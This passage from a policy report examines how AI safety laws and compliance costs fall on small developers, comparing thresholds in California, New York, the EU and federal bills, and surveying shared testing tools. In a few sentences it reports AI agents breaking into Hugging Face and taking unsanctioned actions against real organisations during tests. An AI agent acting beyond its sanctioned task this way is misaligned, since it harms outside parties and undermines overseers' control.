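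The estimate may also be too low for a small developer. It includes €41 million of staff costs for every model, derived from OpenAI's 2022 accounts. If staff costs were a tenth of that, compliance would make up 3.4% of the total for the smallest model instead of 1.34%. The estimate also excludes the red-teaming that leading companies already did, so a developer without a red team would have to pay for one as well.

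The Future Society's compliance cost estimates assume San Francisco salaries and the strictest draft of the AI Act then under negotiation. They predate both the final Act and the code of practice that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply, so they are a rough guide to what those developers now pay.

Some estimates for other kinds of AI are much higher in percentage terms. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate by Laurer and colleagues that complying with the AI Act could take up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and one by Koh and colleagues of up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures don't necessarily conflict with The Future Society's, because €400,000 is about 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system but only 0.4% of the cost of a €100 million one. The European Commission has proposed simpler paperwork for small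 and medium-sized firms, which it expects to save them at least €225 million a year, Eunews (2025) reported.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act classify a frontier developer as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). For a company just above that threshold, the minimal safety programme priced earlier at $600,000 would cost 0.12% of annual revenue.

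Cost estimates for other American rules vary widely. Rinehart (2025) reviewed several in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. The Commerce Department expected a proposed reporting rule for advanced models to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $150 an hour, that is about $50,000 per company. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the highest estimate is less than 0.3% of Moonshot's annual revenue.

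Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and they estimated that compliance would take between 280 and 1,140 hours in the first year. These estimates are weak evidence because the chatbots had no records of actual compliance work to base them on.

California's privacy rules cover many more businesses, most of which use AI but don't develop it. Economists working for the state expected a risk assessment to take 120 hours in the first year and cost $6,768. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire a consultant, which would raise the cost to $17,760. A small firm can therefore pay more than a large one for the same hours of work.

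### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Incumbent lock-in occurs when a rule or cost protects established firms by making it harder for others to enter or grow. Fixed compliance costs can have this effect even if no one intends it. Large companies may also lobby for rules they can afford and their rivals can't. Rinehart worries that AI rules could fall disproportionately on "smaller innovators", and the farm estimates show how that could happen.

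The main reply is that the cost of computing already keeps out nearly every developer that safety duties would exclude. The Future Society counted only six companies that had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations by late 2023. By its figures, abolishing the rules would have cut the cost of such a model from €61.5 million to €60.7 million. An investor willing to pay the lower amount would probably pay the higher one. Compliance is an even smaller share of spending at the frontier today, where the highest compliance cost in the table equals roughly 20 minutes of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure.

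Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed rules can help companies because clear duties reduce uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation, and Abiri's subject is competition between countries. Clear rules could help a large firm more than a small one if the large firm has the lawyers to make use of them.

The reply about computing is convincing for companies that train frontier models, as long as the rules don't delay their releases. A delay could cost more than compliance itself. Moonshot earns about $25 million a month, so if three months of required testing cost it a tenth of its revenue over that period, it would lose $7.5 million, several times any compliance cost in the table. A small developer may also have no other new model to sell during testing, while a large one can keep selling several.

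Developers are also learning to get more out of computing, which makes it a weaker barrier to reaching any given level of ability. If the investment behind a 10^25-operation model fell by 90% and the compliance work stayed the same, compliance would rise from 0.42% to 4% of the total. AI tools might make the compliance work cheaper too, but the fees of outside evaluators and lawyers will probably not fall as quickly as the price of computing.

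Compliance can be a large expense for developers that modify someone else's open-weight model. A startup might spend €1 million adapting one for use in clinics. If it had to do all the compliance work that The Future Society priced for the smallest model it considered, it would spend another €820,000, raising its costs by 82%. A large company could spread the same expense over far more customers.

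## Thresholds and lighter duties for small developers

Lawmakers can spare small developers from a duty by setting a threshold, a level of revenue, computing, users or capability below which the duty doesn't apply. Graduated duties use several thresholds. A developer might have to publish basic facts about its model at the lowest level, test it for dangerous abilities at the next, and pay an outside auditor at the top. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers that have both used a lot of computing and earned a lot of revenue. This protects small firms from paperwork they can't afford, but it also exempts a firm with little revenue and a dangerous model from those heaviest duties.

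Thresholds are hard to set partly because they should cover developers that could do serious harm and exempt those that can't afford to comply. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a firm can afford but a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

### What each trigger misses

| Trigger | Risky developers it misses | Harmless developers it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Firms with strong models and few sales | Rich companies with weak models |
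| Training cost | Firms that build cheaply on someone else's model | Firms that paid a lot for a mediocre model |
| Training computing | Firms that get strong abilities from little computing | Firms with large but unremarkable models |
| Users | Firms whose models a few people could use to do great damage | Popular services with mostly safe uses |
| Capability | Firms whose chatbots harm users without being especially capable | Careful firms with strong safeguards |

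Revenue is the easiest of these to check, because companies already keep accounts. But a developer can become dangerous long before it has revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A model can also do harm before anyone pays for it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

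Training cost is the hardest to check. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) ask what a developer has spent if it pays $10 million to refine a model that cost another company $40 million. They also describe a small model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on about a million worked examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, the research behind the examples cost millions, and all the related research at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. A $100 million threshold could cover or exempt this model, depending on which of these costs count.

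New York's original frontier AI law covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, including at least one model that cost over $5 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version uses a developer's revenue instead.

The main advantage of a threshold based on training computing is that developers can estimate it before they start. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment by the number of fragments in its training data, then by six. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 32 billion parameters per fragment and trained on 15.5 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Its successor, K3, would have needed more than 30 times as much computing as K2 to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in American laws.

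A fixed computing threshold also covers fewer of the dangerous models as methods improve. If each generation of models needs 2.5 times less computing for the same ability, as Moonshot claims for K3, then an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes 4 × 10^25 after one generation and 6.4 × 10^24 after three. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more firms can afford to train models above 10^26 operations, and the rule ends up covering some that are no longer unusually capable.

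A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that grow with use. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a user threshold would be a bad way to find a model that could help one person attack a power grid.

Capability is the measure most closely tied to the risk of catastrophe, but a developer can't measure it until a model exists, and the result depends on the test, as it did for K3. A developer could also test its model half-heartedly to avoid a duty.

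### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

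| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Usually every three months |
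| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

The basic facts include the release date, the languages a model supports and its intended uses, but not test results. Incident reports are more useful, but the state can fine only large developers for failing to file them. The law protects whistleblowers at every frontier developer, so an employee could still sue a small developer for retaliation.

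SB 53 imposes no requirements on developers whose models were all trained with less than 10^26 operations. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged, ten months before Moonshot released K3, that such companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation might then be necessary.

Whether companies of this kind count as large can depend on where the revenue threshold is set. A committee analysis in the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that set it at $100 million. Z.ai, which had $105 million of revenue in 2025, would have been just above that threshold but is far below the final one. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028.

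New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies both thresholds. Its reporting deadline is stricter, giving every frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical incident (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Again, only large developers face civil penalties, which rise to $3 million for repeat violations. They must also register with the state and share the cost of running the office that oversees them. Illinois has also passed a frontier law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

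Neither threshold applies to companies that host other people's models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a firm that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under the New York law. This exemption is reasonable for a travel agency with a chatbot, but it also means that an American company hosting a Chinese open-weight model has no duties under the law. The model's developer may have few duties itself and be outside the jurisdiction of New York's courts.

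It is harder to tell whether SB 53 covers firms that modify a frontier model, but it probably covers only those that do enough training themselves to reach the threshold. The law counts the computing for the original training as well as for later changes, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", so the startup adapting a model for clinics would probably not be covered.

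### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold for its main duties on general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though the Act exempts many open-weight developers from documenting it. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then also evaluate the model, try to make it fail, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

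The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower than the American one, and a small firm above it has the same duties as Google. The European Commission can also extend these duties to a model below the threshold, based on test results, the number of users and other signs of its power. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to need them. So the EU uses computing as a first guess and lets evidence about capability override it, although each exception takes time and argument.

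The Act's allowances for small firms mostly concern paperwork and money. Small firms get simpler forms, lower fees for some assessments, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision. But the EU usually defines a small or medium-sized firm as one with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million of revenue (or €43 million of assets). Moonshot exceeds both the staff and revenue limits, and hardly any developer near the frontier would qualify.

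Fines can even take a larger share of revenue from smaller developers. For most violations of the Act, a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of revenue. But for developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €300 million, or 3% of revenue, for a company with €10 billion of revenue, and €15 million, or 30%, for one with €50 million. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so they might never fine the smaller company that much.

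The EU applies developer duties to modified models more broadly than California does. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a firm that modifies a model counts as the developer of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor used about three times as much computing to turn Moonshot's base model into Composer 2 as Moonshot had used to train the base model, so Cursor would have duties of its own.

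### Three federal proposals

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026, and none had become law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed thresholds. The version introduced in July sorts developers that have used more than 10^26 operations into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

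| Tier in the July version | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, including its risks, and report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, register and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Pay a licensed outside body for continuing checks |

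Developers in the lowest tier would have to do more than they do in California, because their report on each model would have to cover risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The government could also restrict any frontier developer's model in an emergency, whatever the developer's revenue. A developer below 10^26 operations would have no duties under these rules.

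Combining revenue with spending partly fixes the problem of startups that spend heavily before they earn much. At its June rate of revenue, Moonshot would pass $50 million in two months, so its tier would depend on whether it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. But a lab with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which had the same $50 million floor.

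The bill's definition of AI spending includes security and evaluation. A developer that had spent $995 million and then paid for $5 million of safety tests would be classified as large because of the tests. The effect would be small, since most of the spending is on chips and staff, but counting safety work toward the threshold serves no purpose in a law meant to encourage it.

The July version also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials are supposed to account for improvements in algorithms, but those improvements are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because dangerous models will need less computing. The sponsors call the bill "risk-based" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), though it uses money to separate its upper tiers.

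Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the newer MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A developer whose model didn't count as advanced would presumably need no approval. In September, Schiff had called in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors to become "a requirement of all companies".

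The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers for "frontier" models. The announcement gives no threshold and mentions no duties for anyone else. It says states could adopt stronger protections, which would let a state regulate smaller developers that the federal law left out.

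### Moonshot, Character.AI and IBM

Three companies show how differently the triggers work. Moonshot has a strong open-weight model but modest revenue. Character.AI has a small staff but millions of users. IBM has more than $60 billion of revenue, but its Granite models are mostly small and meant for business tasks.

| Possible trigger | Moonshot | Character.AI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $500 million of revenue | No | Almost certainly not | Yes |
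| Over 10^26 training operations | Unclear for K3 | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Over 10 million monthly users | Unclear, since others host its models | Yes | Probably not |
| Close to the best models in ability | Yes in general, less so at hacking | No | No |

A law based only on revenue would cover IBM but not the other two. California avoids that mistake by applying its heavy duties only to developers with both high computing use and high revenue, which exempts IBM. But each added condition also exempts more developers. Moonshot would have only the light duties even if K3 passed 10^26 operations, because its revenue is too low.

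Character.AI also falls outside these frontier laws because of the scale of harm they cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The death of one teenager would not qualify, even if the revenue threshold were lower. A separate California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots, whatever their size, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For everyday harms, a trigger based on the type of product seems better than any of the five in the table, because it targets what makes the service risky.

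### Staying small to avoid a rule

Firms near a threshold may adjust their size instead of their conduct. The best evidence comes from Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies whose public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) was below $75 million.

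Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some exempt companies stayed small to keep the exemption. Compared with a control group, they invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would help hold down the share price. Companies with poor prospects might do several of these things anyway, but buying back outsiders' shares and making more negative disclosures look a lot like an effort to stay under the exemption's size limit.

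Iliev (2010) used the same $75 million limit in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* to measure the effects of compliance. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended. They also paid more for audits, and on balance the rule reduced the market value of small companies. That result is weak evidence on whether small AI developers should have safety duties, because a share price reflects costs and benefits to shareholders, whereas a safety duty is also meant to protect other people.

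A firm's incentive to stay below a threshold depends on the cost of compliance relative to its revenue at that point. Suppose a firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit and would have to spend $600,000 a year, the earlier estimate for a minimal safety programme, once it crossed the threshold. If the threshold were $500 million of revenue, the firm would need only $6 million more in sales to be as well off as before. If it were $5 million, the programme would wipe out the firm's $500,000 profit, and revenue would have to reach $11 million before crossing was worthwhile. A low threshold with a sudden jump in duties is therefore the worst design, and several small steps would be better than one large one.

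AI startups probably won't hold back their sales to avoid a rule that costs a fraction of a percent of revenue, since their investors expect rapid growth. They can more easily adjust how much computing they use. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could avoid American frontier duties by cutting the run by 10%, which would make the model only slightly less capable. It could also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the computing used to train the stronger model might not count toward the developer's total.

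### Britain's small but risky websites

Britain has already debated this question for websites. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires all the services it covers to deal with illegal content and places further duties on "Category 1" services. While the bill was in Parliament, members of the House of Lords won a change that would let ministers choose these services by their features as well as their size, so that a small but dangerous site could qualify.

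The government didn't use that freedom. On the advice of the regulator, Ofcom, it reserved Category 1 for services that recommend content to users and have more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also reshare content. Charities such as Samaritans and the Molly Rose Foundation objected that this left out small sites that do serious harm. Their main example was a suicide forum that the BBC had linked to at least 50 deaths in the UK.

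Ofcom held that the extra duties, such as giving users more control over what they see, suited big platforms and that the basic duties were right for a small site. It set up a team for small but risky services, and in April 2025 it opened an investigation into the forum under the basic duties. The charities wanted the extra duties to apply as well, because some of those duties cover content that is harmful but legal.

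The thresholds also risked covering Wikipedia, which few people consider dangerous. The Wikimedia Foundation feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1 and have to offer identity checks to its volunteer editors. The High Court rejected the foundation's challenge in August 2025, before Ofcom had decided which category Wikipedia belonged in.

The British law still protects people from small providers better than American frontier laws do, because Ofcom could investigate the forum without first showing that it was large. California has no comparable power over a developer that stays below 10^26 training operations. If lawmakers want lighter duties for small AI developers, a regulator must be able to enforce the duties that remain. Under SB 53, even a frontier developer that ignores its reporting duty faces no civil penalty unless it is large.

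### Revenue or capability

Appenzeller and Perault make the fullest case for revenue thresholds. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. The firm has invested in Character.AI, Mistral and the maker of Cursor, and would profit if the law exempted such companies. They argue that a startup has to spend heavily on training long before it earns anything, so thresholds based on cost or computing power put it under the same rules as a technology giant. A company with high revenue, they say, can pay for lawyers and auditors. They also want the law to focus on how people use AI instead of how companies build it.

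Appenzeller and Perault are right that computing and training costs are bad measures of a firm's size. Their argument is weaker on risk. They object that thresholds other than revenue mistake "math and money" for the harms that regulation should prevent, but revenue is also a measure of money and is no closer to those harms.

Revenue isn't even a reliable measure of what a firm can afford. Z.ai earns little, but investors value it so highly that it could easily raise the money for a safety programme. The thresholds that Appenzeller and Perault mention approvingly are also very high. One, from a Texas proposal, is $100 billion of revenue, which would probably have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026.

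The argument for capability triggers is that if a model helps someone cause $100 billion of damage, the victims lose as much whether its developer has 300 employees or 30,000. A small developer is also less likely to be able to pay for that damage. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require any developer above a computing threshold, whatever its revenue, to submit its models for government testing before release.

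The best objection to capability triggers is that they are complicated, hard for developers to predict and hard for outsiders to verify. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider all three issues when it recommends annual updates to the law's definitions. Revenue thresholds are simple and easy to verify, and computing thresholds are easy to predict. Under a capability trigger, a startup might spend $50 million on a model and only then discover that it must do months of safety work.

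Lawmakers could reduce that uncertainty by using a computing threshold as a simple first screen, set low enough to allow for better algorithms, and testing only the models above it. Most developers would never need the test. If a tested model showed no dangerous abilities, its developer would have no further duties. Otherwise, the developer would know before release which precautions the law required.

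Lawmakers can also set different triggers for different duties. Quarterly summaries, registration and detailed published frameworks have high fixed costs, so they should be required only of firms with high revenue. Duties to test for dangerous abilities, secure the model and report serious incidents should depend on what the model can do. For a firm of Moonshot's size, the minimal programme priced earlier costs too little to justify exempting a model near the frontier. A ten-person firm with a model that strong would have a better case for help paying for the programme than for releasing the model untested.

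## Shared evaluation tools and public testing

Letting a small developer use a test that someone else has built is often the cheapest way to help it test its model. Shared evaluation infrastructure means tests, software, computing or staff that many developers use and none pays for alone. In 2026, any developer can download good testing software for free. Government experts who examine models before release are much scarcer, and they work mostly with the largest American companies.

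### Paying once instead of twenty times

Suppose 20 developers each need a test suite that costs $5 million to build. If each builds its own, they spend $100 million on building. If they build one together and each spends $100,000 running it on its own model, they spend $7 million in total, or $350,000 each. With *n* developers, a building cost of *F* and a running cost of *r*, each pays *F*/*n* + *r*. Adding developers lowers *F*/*n*, but each still pays at least *r*.

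An equal split still takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, so the members might divide the building cost in proportion to revenue instead. The table is for a hypothetical group made up of Firm A from the earlier example, with $10 billion of revenue, and 19 firms like Firm B, with $50 million each.

| Arrangement | Firm A pays | Each firm like B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds alone | $5 million (0.05% of revenue) | $5 million (10%) |
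| Shared, equal split | $350,000 (0.0035%) | $350,000 (0.7%) |
| Shared, building cost split by revenue | $4.67 million (0.047%) | $123,000 (0.25%) |

Even in the last row, where Firm A covers 91% of the building cost, it pays less than it would alone.

The $93 million saving is probably an overestimate, because most of the small firms would never have built a $5 million suite. If only five of the 20 would have done so, sharing cuts the industry's spending from $25 million to $7 million and raises the number of developers that test from five to 20. Anyone who judged the industry by its safety spending per unit of risk would see a 72% fall and might conclude that developers had become careless.

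### What each developer still has to do

A shared test can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but someone then has to retrain the model or build a filter and check that the fix works. For a closed model, only the developer can do this. Monitoring is also hard to share. Developers can use the same software to flag suspicious conversations, but each has to run it on its own users' data and decide whom to ban.

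An outside service could watch the alarms of 20 small developers at night, but someone with authority over each model would still have to decide whether to switch it off. OpenAI had a working alarm in June 2026, but its on-call staff still advised that the test behind the Hugging Face attack could continue.

The minimal safety programme priced earlier at $600,000 a year included $150,000 for the dangerous-capability evaluation. A developer that got the evaluation free would still have to pay the other $450,000. Round-the-clock cover by five people would add $1.2 million to the cost of the one responder already in the programme. Sharing evaluations therefore helps more with harms that depend on what a model can do, which a test can find before release, than with everyday harms, where most of the work comes after release.

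### Free software

The UK's AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024. Testers use it to give a model a multi-step task, score the result and log everything the model did. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests. Startups can use Inspect on the same free terms as governments, according to the OECD's *Inspect* catalogue entry.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software. AISI quotes Apollo's explanation that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". At the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for a specialist, each month of work saved is worth $25,000. But as an evaluator, Apollo already had people who knew what to test, and a developer without such people would save less.

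In June 2026 AISI also published a guide to the equipment that supports the tests, including how to run untrusted code and host the largest open-weight models. Containment is the part a small developer is most likely to get wrong, and even AISI has done so. It disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and it has since tightened its security. A ten-person firm running the same kind of test on rented servers would probably do worse, which is a reason to share secure laboratories as well as software.

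MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety grades, offers standard tests that developers of any size can use. But developers may not take the tests or publish their results. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report scores on capability tests, while few report scores on tests of safety and fairness.

For everyday harms, the most useful free tools come from ROOST, a nonprofit that launched in February 2025 with $28 million of initial funding, according to its launch letter. Its Coop software sends flagged content to human reviewers, records their decisions and files reports of child abuse material with the American clearing house for them. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announcement says that one unnamed adopter with tens of millions of users expects to cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%, an estimate that excludes reviewers' wages. Discord donated a second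 program, Osprey, which helps teams investigate and respond to incidents (François, 2025). François's *ROOST in Review* also lists overloaded small and mid-size teams among the complaints ROOST heard most often, and those teams would need time to install the free software before it could reduce their load.

### Who gets tested before release

The US government's CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and have been renegotiated but remain in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, and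 some of the testing can take place in classified settings. Companies could not buy this kind of testing elsewhere. All five companies are among the largest in the industry or have a rich parent company.

AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*), or about 15 a year. Its named partners at the time were Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and in 2026 it added Microsoft and the voice company ElevenLabs. Cohere and ElevenLabs are much smaller than the others, but AISI describes its partnership with Cohere as a general commitment to work together and its partnership with ElevenLabs as research on voice AI. It doesn't promise tests before release in either description.

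Access also depends on politics. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release. It has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

AISI deliberately concentrates on the leaders. Its 2024 report *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained that it chose models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and admitted that this could miss other risky systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds a second criterion, how likely people are to use a model where the stakes are high. Both criteria favour large developers, and both are sensible if the institute can test only 15 models a year.

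Shared evaluation tools and public testing work badly for small developers of open-weight models. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading it after the weights were already public. Nobody can recall open weights, so these developers have the most to gain from testing before release, but as far as public announcements show, they receive the least of it. Three of the most important, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and China is not among the ten members that AISI (2026) lists for the international network of government testing institutes.

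American policy may widen the gap. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. It would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption saves small developers work but also leaves them without the review. The White House previewed the framework with selected companies and, Semafor reported, generally left out smaller and open-source ones. More than 25 organisations from left and right then asked the White House to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that showing the rules only to the largest companies could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". The framework was still secret on September 10, according to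 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI companies set up in 2023, restricts its membership by design. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A new member must show that it has the resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale and promise three years of financial support. Other companies would qualify on capability alone. Under the definition on the Forum's *Our mission* page, a model is frontier if it beats everything that has been in wide use for at least a year, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably qualifies on general ability.

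Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. A small developer outside the agreement may learn of a new jailbreak only when someone uses it. But outsiders can benefit from a $12 million research fund that the forum supports. The fund awarded about $9.2 million to 23 recipients in its first two rounds, an average of $400,000 each, according to the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). One grant went toward a 322-question test of practical virology. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test, so a small developer should be able to measure this dangerous capability without hiring virologists to write questions.

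| Resource | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| AISI's Inspect and ready-made tests | Anyone |
| ROOST's review and incident software | Anyone |
| MLCommons' safety tests | Developers of any size |
| Frontier Model Forum's threat sharing | Six large member companies |
| CAISI's tests before release | Five large developers, by agreement |
| AISI's tests before release | Mostly large developers, by agreement |

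Governments could extend a basic version of pre-release testing to small developers without many new staff. AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers, starting with automated tests that took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Only worrying results led to manual work, and only the most worrying led to several weeks of expert red-teaming. A team that ran two-week tests one after another could cover 26 models a year. AISI warned that quick tests are inaccurate and may miss what a skilled user could get a model to do, so a good result would not guarantee safety, but it would give small developers that are currently untested an outside result.

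### Shared safety work in other industries

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. They should check orders for parts of dangerous viruses, but a small supplier can hardly build its own database of threats. Two nonprofits, SecureDNA and IBBIS (which provides the Common Mechanism), now offer free screening software. The supplier still needs someone to examine flagged orders and find out who the customer is.

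In a test described in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The test shows how large the gap in screening was, but the free tools were too new for it to show whether they close that gap. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins and found that existing screening programs missed many of the new versions. After a repair, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. A repair to a shared program protects every supplier that installs it, but a flaw exposes them all. AI has already had a shared flaw, since all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner.

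The American nuclear industry shares people as well as tools. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but not with the public, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. At a typical plant, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s.

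The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after the accident, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer review seems to need the backing of a regulator that can act when a member ignores advice.

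Regular inspections also cost money. Around 2010, INPO spent roughly $100 million a year, or about $1 million per American reactor. The Frontier Model Forum had revenue of $3 million in 2025, which is enough for meetings, guidance and some research grants but would not cover regular inspections of six of the world's largest developers, let alone small ones.

Social media companies share a database of terrorist content through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube started. A member that finds a terrorist video adds its digital fingerprint, and the others can then recognise copies without finding the video themselves. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, Facebook shared the fingerprints of more than 800 versions of the attacker's video. JustPaste.it, a tiny Polish site for sharing text, also gained access to the database.

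By the early 2020s the shared list held more than two million fingerprints, but that number doesn't measure how much harm the list prevented. Fingerprints also match only material that somebody has already found, which is why X's filters were a poor defence against newly edited Grok images. A shared list of jailbreaks would have the same limit, since attackers can look for new ones.

Free safety consultations for small employers are the closest model for public testing of small developers. In every American state, a small firm can ask for an expert to inspect its workplace. The visit is confidential and separate from enforcement, so the expert issues no fines. In return, the employer must promise to correct any serious hazards.

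The evidence that consultations reduce injuries is weak. Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003) found that injury claims at fixed workplaces in Washington State fell by about 22% after an enforcement inspection, compared with 7% at workplaces that had neither an inspection nor a consultation. Claims did not fall comparably after consultations. Firms that ask for advice may differ from others, so this is only weak evidence that advice does nothing. The evidence for inspections backed by penalties is much stronger. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used California's random selection of workplaces for inspection and found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

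A free test is probably most useful when the developer must act on the result. For example, a government could offer a small developer free pre-release testing on the condition that it fixes serious faults before publishing the weights.

### Will developers cut their own spending?

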